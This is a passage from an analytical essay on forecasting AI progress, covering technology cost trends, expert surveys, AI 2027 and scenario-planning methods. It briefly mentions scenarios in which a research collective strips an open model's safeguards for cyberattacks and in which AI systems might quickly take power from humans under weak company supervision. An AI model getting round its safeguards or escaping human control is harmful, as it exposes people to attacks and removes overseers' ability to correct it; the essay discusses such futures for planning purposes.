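| **Known drivers** | Known, and people barely affect them | Emissions, stated as assumptions | Mostly hidden inside the time trend |
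| **Stable structure** | The same physical laws throughout | Physics holds, though models differ on feedbacks | Trends usually last, with some breaks |
| **Measurable parameters** | Measured very precisely | Partly measured | Estimated from short series |
| **Track record** | Centuries of successful predictions | Published projections going back to 1970 | Thousands of tests on past data |

Orbits meet every condition, and predictions of them are precise enough to run satellite navigation. Van der Leeuw attributes such successes, along with engineers' predictions about engines and bridges, to a nearly complete understanding of the dynamics. Even these predictions have limits. Craig and colleagues note that chaos theory and quantum mechanics set bounds on what anyone can predict, though they also allow scientists to calculate those bounds.

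Climate scientists can't forecast emissions reliably, so they satisfy the condition on drivers by stating their assumptions about emissions. Their results are therefore projections, and a fair check of them has to allow for any difference between the assumed and actual forcing, as Hausfather's team did.

Technology costs are a closer comparison for AI because they too depend on invention, investment and policy, which might seem to make them unpredictable.

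### Forecasting the cost of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, polyester, solar panels and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Their starting point was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its general form, the law holds that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, with a different percentage for each technology. They wrote it as

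y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so the effect of a shock persists. In the more usual version, costs scatter around a fixed trend line and a bad year has no lasting effect.

They tested the equation by *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated μ from the latest six years of costs, extended the trend, and compared the result with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

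Before looking at the results, they worked out how large the errors should be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, since a small error in the slope puts the forecast further off every year. Six years of data give five yearly changes, so m is 5. The formula then gives 1.2 at one year, 10 at five years and 100 at 20 years. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. The two terms are equal at five years. By 20 years the misjudged trend contributes 80 of the 100, and having 16 yearly changes instead of five would cut that 80 to 25.

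The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, so that good years tend to follow good years. This adds a parameter, which they set to 0.63 to match the observed errors. A direct estimate from the individual cost series gave only 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. The fit is therefore good partly because they chose the parameter to match the errors, although it's still impressive that one value works across 20 horizons and so many technologies. They also found some evidence, from a much smaller set of data, that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years.

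They then applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Using data up to 2013, they estimated a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their parameters give a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents per watt, down from 82 cents, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to more than a dollar. That range is wide for one of the best-tested methods in technology forecasting, but someone choosing between power sources could use it because there is evidence about how often such ranges are right.

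The study makes the method look better than it would have looked to a forecaster at the time, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by their whole history, including the years that the hindcasts covered. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was among the 13 they left out. They also report that American experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three for several decades, so people at the time evidently didn't know which group it belonged to. The results apply to technologies already known to be improving, and only to their unit costs, which Farmer and Lafond chose because they had the data and could compare it across technologies. Unit costs are easier to compare over time for electricity, since a kilowatt-hour stays much the same, than for televisions, which have improved dramatically and which Farmer and Lafond give as an example of a product whose cost is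 hard to measure in constant units.

Moore's law relates costs only to the passage of time, while an older rule, Wright's law, relates them to cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and in the vast majority of cases the two rules' errors were in the same direction and of similar size. Production of most of the technologies studied grew roughly exponentially for long periods, which makes the effects of time and production hard to separate. A trend may therefore forecast well for years without showing what would happen if production stopped growing. Similarly, AI trends recorded while spending was rising may forecast well without showing what would happen if spending stopped rising.

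METR's record of time horizons starts in 2019, so it is about as long as the data series used for each hindcast. If AI progress behaved like the technologies in the study, a misjudged trend would be the main source of error in any forecast more than about six or seven years ahead. The errors could also be larger than usual, because the technologies that improved fastest also improved least regularly.

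### Forecasts that change the outcome

Published forecasts of human-level AI, unlike those of eclipses, may well affect when the event happens, because investors, researchers and governments read them. Peterson and colleagues call this problem *reflexivity*. It threatens two of the conditions, known drivers and a stable structure.

The effect on drivers is easier to see. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match the pace it predicted.

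A forecast can also change the relationships its model relies on. Suppose a model includes an equation, fitted to past cases, for how long governments take to regulate a new technology. If legislators believe a forecast of very fast takeoff, they may prepare emergency powers in advance, and the equation would then no longer accurately predict how long regulation takes.

A modeller could in principle allow for the reaction. Suppose that when people expect AI to reach some milestone in f years, their investments cause it to arrive in

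A = 6 + 0.4f

years. If everyone expects to wait 20 years, the true wait is 14. A modeller who works this out and publishes "14 years" raises investment, and the wait falls to 11.6. Publishing 11.6 brings it down to about 10.6. Only a forecast of 10 years comes true once people believe it.

If early dates frighten governments into slowing development, so that A = 20 − f, then a forecast of eight years produces a wait of 12, and a forecast of 12 produces a wait of eight. Ten is again the only forecast that comes true, but a modeller who corrects each forecast to match the last result will never reach it. In either case the modeller has to know how strongly people will react, and there are few data for estimating that.

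A forecast can influence behaviour without coming true. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that electricity demand would grow steadily and that nuclear power would supply a growing share of it. Craig and colleagues describe the forecast as designed to sell nuclear plants. Its optimism influenced utilities, which subsidised early orders. But after the oil shocks electricity demand grew much more slowly, nuclear costs didn't fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had vanished.

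Reflexivity also makes track records harder to interpret. Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast of trouble may fail because people acted on it, in which case it succeeded as a warning. This is a fair point about some warnings, and interviews with people involved in energy policy found that certain forecasts did influence policy. But anyone whose warning fails can claim that people acted on it, so the claim needs evidence of what people did differently and whether it was enough to change the outcome.

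### The case for a "least bad" model

AI forecasting fails several of these conditions. The strongest argument for publishing predictive models of it anyway is that people will forecast with or without them. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model, one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency or compared with data. When people ask, "Can you validate your model?", Epstein asks whether they can validate theirs. An explicit model at least lets others repeat the calculation and change the assumptions. As an example of how badly inventors predict, Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* cites George Westinghouse, who invented a compressed-air train brake and thought that trains would probably never exceed 30 miles an hour. Readers could not test a bare statement like that until a faster train ran.

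Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in 2025 after a critic published a detailed critique of the model behind that scenario's dates. He argued that forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is important, and that a forecast covering all the major factors has to rely on intuitive estimates for several parameters. Publishing such a model shows readers where the dates come from and gives others something to improve. Lifland considered the *AI 2027* model the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged critics to produce a better one.

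The exchange supports part of this defence. Because the model was explicit, unlike a hunch, the critic was able to find mistakes in it, and the *AI 2027* team agreed to fix most of them and paid the critic $500. Lifland also reported that building and revising the model had changed the team's expectations, sometimes towards later dates, so they weren't simply putting numbers on a fixed opinion.

Lifland did concede that the number of free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecasts. When another critic compared the work unfavourably with climate modelling, Lifland also conceded that climate is fundamentally better suited to grounded quantitative modelling than AGI is, but added that climate researchers also seem to disagree about parameters on qualitative grounds. They do, but they have well-tested physics to limit the possible equations and decades of projections to check. AGI modellers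 have neither, so they have to rely much more on intuition.

Another commenter objected that a forecast shouldn't be judged only against other forecasts. If the author chooses both the equation and its parameters by intuition, the commenter argued, the author might as well draw the graph by hand. That goes a little too far, since a calculation, unlike a hand-drawn curve, can reveal that someone's intuitions contradict each other. But the commenter is right that the best available model may not be good enough to act on.

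The testing centre from earlier, for example, is worth building only if the one-month mark has more than a 30% chance of being reached before 2028. Suppose the least bad model gives 35%, but equally defensible parameters give anything from 15% to 50%. The model is still useful for identifying which parameters the decision depends on, but its 35% estimate doesn't justify the government building the centre, even if there is no better model.

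One participant in the discussion argued that it would be more honest for a modeller who can't give a reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 to report the whole range. Lifland agreed that nobody could determine the parameters precisely, but thought such models were still worth publishing, mainly because they offered new frameworks for thinking about the question. That is a good reason to build them, and it is similar to those given by Epstein, who lists 16 reasons for modelling other than prediction, including explaining, guiding data collection and finding the core uncertainties. A government can benefit from models in all these ways without using the 35% in its budget calculations.

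The alternative to an elaborate model is often a simpler explicit one, such as a trend line, and Farmer and Lafond offer their method as a benchmark for this kind of comparison. Lifland objects that relying on a simple trend leaves out factors likely to matter, such as AI speeding up AI research. The objection is serious, but each added factor brings parameters that someone has to estimate. If the elaborate model can't outperform the trend on past data, its extra detail gives no reason to trust its dates more, though it may still reveal possibilities that the trend misses.

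## Scenario analysis, the argument for it and the objections

Lifland responded to the weakness of long-range AI forecasts by publishing a model anyway and continuing to improve it. Vipul Naik had instead concluded in 2014 that numerical forecasts of AI were worth recording, especially for the next few years, but that most of the effort should go into writing and analysing scenarios.

### Naik's argument

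The argument for scenario analysis starts from how uncertain AI forecasts are. They combine uncertainty about hardware with uncertainty about software, and hardware alone was hard to forecast because Moore's law seemed about to fail after roughly 50 years. Informed people also disagreed enormously. Naik cited an example from Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which one person in a discussion expected an AI capable of improving itself within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser himself thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away.

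The range has narrowed since then, but it is still wide. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, a project it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, defining AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of a date after 2065, a range that gives little help in deciding on a 20-year investment.

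Naik also argued that asking experts for numbers can give a false sense of precision. Philip Tetlock's research had shown that unaided expert judgement is worth little, and an expert who answers "2045" in a survey may never have considered what would have to happen by 2040. Writing a scenario forces the expert to consider it. Naik admitted that writers can also get too absorbed in an imagined world, but he thought this was the smaller danger.

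The complaint applies to unaided experts rather than to all numerical forecasts. Naik accepted that forecasts improve when people see historical data, pool their estimates and learn from their mistakes, which is easier over short periods. Scenario writers lack feedback too, so Naik suggested covering 10 to 15 years at a time and starting new scenarios from the end of each old one. Three scenarios per period would produce nine paths after two periods and 27 after three, unless some merged.

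Finally, Naik pointed to climate, energy, transport and public finance, where analysts rely more on scenarios as they look further ahead. Naik conceded that some of them may do so simply because they are afraid of being proved wrong. A bigger problem with the comparison is that climate scientists vary the emissions and then run every scenario through well-tested physics. Their success is a reason to use scenarios for unknown drivers, but only weak evidence that scenarios help when the dynamics are also unknown.

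One reader commented that Naik was better at criticizing numerical forecasts than at defending scenarios, and that perhaps neither method was any good. This is the main gap in the argument, because even if experts can't forecast AI, scenarios written by the same experts may be no more useful.

### How well people have forecast AI

Corin Katzke made a more modest argument in 2024, recommending scenario planning as a complement to forecasting because neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters had predicted AI reliably. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but Katzke expects most to work in only some, so planners will still have to judge which scenarios are more likely. Scenario planning at least helps them identify which forecasts they need.

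Katzke's evidence came from several forecasting exercises and the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which produced the median dates of 2047 and 2116 for two similar-sounding milestones. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before. The respondents disagreed widely, so most of them had to be wrong, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. The paper reporting the survey warned that the answers "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

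Question wording has caused problems in other surveys too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey on existential risk in which rewording a question changed people's probability estimates by a factor of 750,000. A member of the institute's team replied that very small probabilities are especially hard to elicit. That is a plausible explanation, but AI forecasters ask about just such a small probability, the risk of extinction. The main complaint was that the institute had asked the experts on its newer panel how the panel would judge AI progress in 2030, then presented the answers as the probability of that progress. An expert who gave rapid progress no chance might still expect a few colleagues to judge that it had happened. The institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

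Katzke's next piece of evidence was a 2019 tournament on AI progress at Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. An analysis found that the pooled forecasts only narrowly beat chance and were worse than the site's usual forecasts of numerical quantities. A study of another set of AI questions on the site was more favorable, reporting a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so perfect foresight scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 54.5% every time would score 0.207, so the forecasts contained only a little information.

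The most ambitious exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. After months of debate, the experts still estimated a much higher risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. One participating superforecaster reported noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, so the tournament may not have fairly tested what the best-informed people could achieve.

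Katzke could cite the disagreement but not the forecasts' accuracy, because few of the questions had been settled. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups did badly on the four about AI. This table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

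| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

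These four mistakes aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two trivial rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. These results support Naik's distrust of individual experts. They also support trend extrapolation, which is a simple predictive model rather than a scenario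 method. However, the questions were easy for the two rules, because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. The increases from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to eight are each about 1.2 doublings, but the medians imply about eight months for the first and at least three years for the second. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, and the two medians needn't describe any one person's view. But an expert writing out the years in order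 would notice this sort of tension.

The evidence that forecasting is poor is therefore stronger than when Katzke wrote, at least for forecasts that rely on judgement. It is less clear that scenarios avoid the problem. Superforecasters who gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance would probably have left it out of a set of four plausible futures. But scenario planners have one advantage, since they can include an important future even if they think it unlikely.

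### From three scenarios to fifteen million

The simplest sets of scenarios vary one factor. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Anton Korinek uses three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. A ministry considering a ten-year retraining programme could go through all three in an afternoon. Anthropic has similarly varied the difficulty of making AI safe, using an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic case.

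Katzke combines the two lists into a grid of nine scenarios, which can show interactions that neither list would. Judged on timing alone, AGI in 20 years may look better than AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier date might be better because people would get the benefits sooner. Many planners use a smaller grid with two extremes on each axis, as Wack did in the first attempt at Shell.

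Each additional uncertainty multiplies the number of combinations. Hua and Belfield wanted to know how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI developed. They chose five variables: which input matters most to AI progress, how fast AI develops, what it can do, how many actors are developing it, and who those actors are and whether they compete or cooperate. Four of the variables had three values and the last had six, so there were

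3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486

combinations. At ten minutes each, they would take 81 hours to consider. Hua and Belfield instead examined the law against one variable at a time, which was manageable but gave up most of the interactions that make combining variables worthwhile.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept the combinations and analyzed them by computer. The 15 million combinations mentioned earlier come from four variables with four possible values each and ten with three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544). Their method, *general morphological analysis*, makes such numbers manageable by ruling out pairs of values that can't occur together. There are only 981 pairs of values from different variables. Ruling out one pair of values from two three-valued variables removes a ninth of all the combinations, or about 1.7 million.

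Kilian and colleagues then asked people with varying expertise to rate how likely each value was and how much impact it would have. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 of impact ratings. They averaged the ratings for each pair of values, used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores, and based four scenarios on the groups.

The result looks more objective than it is, partly because the researchers choose the number of clusters. Respondents also rated each value separately, so two values can land in the same cluster because their scores are similar, even if neither makes the other more likely. The likelihood ratings aren't probabilities in the usual sense. For the arrival of advanced AI, respondents gave 42% to under 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to over 40 years, which adds up to 151%. The four scenarios can still be useful stories, but they aren't a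 thorough survey of the possibilities, even though the process started with fifteen million combinations.

To handle many variables, Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram with arrows showing how 26 factors influence each other and the risk of a catastrophe. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects through the diagram. Katzke considers the approach fragile because all the effects depend on having drawn the right arrows for a situation that has never occurred.

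### Ten endings from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 that shows how much of the work depends on judgement. According to its account of the method, the team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions, kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI agents can make the entire AI research process at least three times as fast. Others are whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

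Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, checking two or three answers at a time. For example, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought only rapid gains from such research would make AI a high enough national priority. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten by grouping similar ones and deciding which futures policymakers most needed to see. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, which the team then revised.

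One of the four exclusions covers futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team considered these plausible but left them out because they were less relevant to policy. That is reasonable for a set intended to help governments prepare, but it means the share of scenarios that go badly is not a measure of risk.

*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. Readers can sort them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data, AI agents remain unreliable and investors lose interest. In 2027 a leading company makes a last attempt with a huge training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, and AI becomes a useful, ordinary technology. In the other,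 the training run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective then breaks the model's safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of cyberattacks.

### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Critics often object that scenarios are unfalsifiable. A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance just before it happens gets a bad score, but someone who writes four scenarios can always reply that they were only possibilities. Naik responded by attaching signposts to each scenario, so that evidence can count for or against it.

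This works if the signposts are specific. "Plateau" has AI capabilities levelling off by late 2026, so a major advance in AI at that point would count against it. But one of its endings has progress resuming in 2027, so a defender could argue that the breakthrough had merely come a little early. To prevent this, "Plateau" would have to state in advance which observation, by which date, would be grounds for abandoning the scenario.

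Even then, signposts test individual scenarios, not the set. If "Plateau" fails, four others remain, and a set with enough variety will usually contain something that resembles what happened. The set itself fails only when events take a course that none of its scenarios prepared planners for. This does test the set, but only weakly, because vaguer scenarios make the test easier to pass. Wheatcroft and colleagues list standards that discourage vagueness. A scenario should be plausible, consistent and clearly different from the others, give specific insight, and challenge the conventional view.

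### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

A more serious objection concerns psychology. Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable, because everything that was already in it still has to happen as well. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Yet a detailed story often feels more believable than a bare claim. Judging it more probable for that reason is the *conjunction fallacy*.

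Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Every step seems safe, but the probability of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Adding a prediction of who wins a presidential election, with a 40% chance of being right, lowers that probability to 14%, though the new detail will probably make the story more vivid. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, acknowledges a related effect, the *simulation heuristic*, which leads people to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

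Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that team, accepts the arithmetic. In Sun's interview with him, *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he said that *AI 2027* was extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. The scenario names a winner of the 2028 election because the story needed one, he said, and the team wasn't at all confident in the choice. He defends the scenario by arguing that reality may still broadly resemble it.

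That defence is sound but incomplete. An outcome can be much more probable than any one path to it. If four mutually exclusive stories each have a 14% chance and share an ending, that ending has at least a 56% chance. Readers who find a flaw in one story and conclude that its ending won't happen are making the opposite mistake. But a single story doesn't show how many other paths lead to the same ending, so readers can't work out the ending's probability from it.

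A set of scenarios reduces the danger, because readers have several vivid futures to weigh against each other. But a future that nobody has written up will still seem less likely than the ones in the set.

### Choosing without probabilities

Planners have to divide a limited budget among several dangers, and a set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't show which danger deserves more. Some authors leave probabilities out on principle. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it.

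Wheatcroft and colleagues also give technical reasons against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Probabilities are well defined only if the scenarios cover every possible outcome, and most sets leave out many. A scenario that specifies the exact price of electricity in every year has practically no chance of coming true as written. The decision-maker may also influence which future occurs, so the probabilities depend on the decision they are supposed to inform.

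Britain's National Grid has used a rule for choosing without probabilities called *least worst regret*. Regret is the difference between what an option costs in a given scenario and what the best option for that scenario would have cost. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the option with the smallest one. Suppose a government must decide whether to build an AI safety institute now or wait, and its total costs in Korinek's three scenarios, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

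| | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 4 | 50 | 40 |

Building now has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the choice under the rule. If an adviser leaves out AGI in five years as too unlikely, the largest regret from waiting drops to zero, and waiting becomes the choice instead. Wheatcroft and colleagues, who consider the case for the rule weak, point out that leaving out a scenario because it seems unlikely is already a judgement about probability.

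With probabilities, the government would compare average costs. Building now would be better if the probability of AGI in five years were above a threshold between 13% and 20%, depending on how the remaining probability was divided between the other two scenarios. The scenarios are still useful because the government now knows which probability to ask forecasters for and how precise it has to be. Katzke recommends this division of labour.

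Forecasters can also give probabilities within each scenario and leave readers to judge how likely each scenario is. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about several dangers, assuming particular rates of AI progress. Karger and colleagues did the same with economists in March 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The economists expected 59.2% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress was slow, 57% if it was moderate and 55% if it was rapid, compared with 62.6% in 2025. For rapid progress alone, their range ran from 45.5% to 61%. That range is more than three times as wide as the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, so knowing which scenario was coming would have removed little of the uncertainty.

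Authors who refuse to give probabilities often imply them anyway. Wheatcroft and colleagues quote a National Grid manager who said that the company attached no probabilities to its scenarios and liked to think they were equally plausible. The Centre for Future Generations published no likelihoods, but one of its main conclusions is that futures with little disruption from AI are unlikely. A rough probability would be easier to challenge than remarks like these.

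### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Even a well-constructed set of scenarios is a waste of time if it doesn't lead to better decisions. Neither Naik nor Katzke cites a study in which planners who used scenarios did better than planners who didn't. The usual evidence is Shell's experience in the 1970s, which is a single case, and the method's popularity. Governments and large companies do use it, and the Centre for Future Generations found precedents for its own approach in Norwegian security planning and in the British government's AI scenarios for 2030. But organisations can use a method for years without knowing whether it works, especially when the results of their decisions take decades to appear.

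Even Wheatcroft and colleagues, who favour scenario analysis, write that no really coherent theory of scenarios exists. One of Naik's readers asked whether the understanding gained from scenarios would change what Naik did.

Researchers could test at least part of this by giving 40 teams the same planning problem, having half of them work through a set of scenarios first, and then confronting all the teams with an unexpected development. If the teams with scenarios noticed it sooner or their plans worked better, that would be evidence for the method, although success in an exercise lasting a few days might not carry over to a ministry. Until such results exist for AI, the case for scenarios rests mainly on the weakness of the alternatives. That justifies running a few workshops more easily than reorganising a planning department around scenarios.

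### The case for one detailed story

Defenders of a scenario forecast such as *AI 2027* argue, unlike advocates of scenario sets, that writing one story step by step exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a general argument.

The AI Futures Project uses this idea to suggest a test for policy proposals. Someone who supports a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at every stage what happens next and whether each actor is still following its own interests. Suppose the proposal is to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done with earlier technologies. In the story, general human-level AI takes over office work, and the retrained workers move into manual jobs. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how long it will be before AI researchers automate those too. If that happens soon, retraining may not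 help for long, even if it seemed sensible by analogy with earlier technologies.

The team found a gap in its own plans while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could outperform human programmers. Neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its actual policy priorities to match.

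Stories can also reveal possibilities that nobody was looking for. While preparing *AI 2027*, the team ran war games with participants playing governments and companies. In one, according to Sun's interview, a player asked whether very capable AI could build a reliable lie detector. The players soon realized that it would let rival leaders prove they were keeping a treaty. It would also let a president test officials for loyalty, which in the game led to a coup and a countercoup. Reliable lie detection could matter a great deal to a treaty on AI, even if the events in the game never happen.

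A detailed scenario also helps people find out where they disagree. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether AI could quickly take power from humans. If each writes down what happens month by month, they may find that they agree until AI systems start doing most of the research, and disagree only about how companies would supervise those systems. One researcher made this point to a critic of scenario forecasts, and suggested that they could resolve their differences most quickly if the critic described a rival future in the same detail.

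The AI Futures Project lists several drawbacks of the method. A story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, so readers may spend their time arguing about trivial details. Writing one can also make authors more confident without reducing their confusion. The team thinks the biggest risk may be becoming too attached to one future, and it recommends policies that would also work in many others. A reader added that the test relies too much on actors following their interests, when real leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The project addresses this kind of problem by letting authors write actors who depart from self-interest, as long as they give a reason, but that doesn't help authors predict a whim.

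A detailed scenario can be a recommendation rather than a forecast, which is how the AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040*. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Critics should therefore ask whether the plan could work and whether each government would have reason to follow it. The governments may well do something else, but that wouldn't count against *AI 2040* as it would against *AI 2027*.

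Several stories as thorough as *AI 2027* would give planners both breadth and detail, but writing them would take a lot of work. Kokotajlo estimated that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, so four such stories would take at least ten person-years. The team also held a contest for scenarios by other people, but it attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor. A planner with a small budget usually has to choose between one detailed story, which is better for finding a missing step in a plan, and several rougher ones, which are better for checking whether the plan suits more than one future.

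## Timeline forecasts tested against the conditions

Whether planners write one story or several, they usually want to know how likely the early dates are, and most published answers come from timeline models. Nearly all of these models work in the same way. The modeller picks a quantity that has been growing steadily, decides what value of it would mark the arrival of advanced AI, and calculates when the trend will get there:

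wait = d × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Here d is the doubling time, which forecasters can usually measure better than the threshold. Every factor of two in the threshold moves the date by d.

| Quantity | Recent growth | Value taken to mark advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3 to 4 times a year | An amount that the modeller estimates separately, often from the human brain |
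| Time horizon | Doubles about every four months | Anything from six weeks to ten years of human work, or no finite length |
| Revenue of AI companies | 4 to 10 times a year | A large share of the world economy |
| Speed-up of coding by AI | Gain over unaided work doubles in about five months | Coding 20 to 32 times as fast |

### Training computation

Training computation is the easiest of these to forecast a year or two ahead. It has grown three- to fourfold a year, according to a figure from Whitfill's team that *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, cites. Much of next year's supply is already on order or under construction. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, along with capital investment and scaling laws, which describe the regular relation between a model's training computation and its performance.

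Further ahead, progress depends heavily on spending. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on computing this year and wants 3.5 times as much computation every year, while better chips give it 1.4 times as much per dollar. Its spending has to grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching about $1.2 trillion a year after six years. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that further growth would start to cost trillions of dollars around 2030. Some people inside AI companies have therefore described their timelines as having two peaks. Either AGI arrives during the rapid build-up, or the build-up ends without it and many years of slower progress follow.

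A forecast of computation in 2028 meets all five conditions reasonably well, but a forecast for 2036 lacks known drivers. Neither gives a date for AGI, because that also requires an estimate of how much computation AGI needs.

### Requirements taken from the human brain

The oldest method of forecasting human-level AI starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

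Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to *train* something like a human brain, rather than to run one. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computation and compared the requirement with the computation developers were likely to have each year. The median date was about 2050.

Effective compute then grew faster than the models of that period projected. *METR Time Horizons* puts its current growth at roughly tenfold a year, a rate that crosses a gap of six orders of magnitude in six years, compared with ten years at fourfold growth. Tom Davidson's later model also based its compute requirement on the brain, and gave 2040 with its original settings. With updated figures for computing and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

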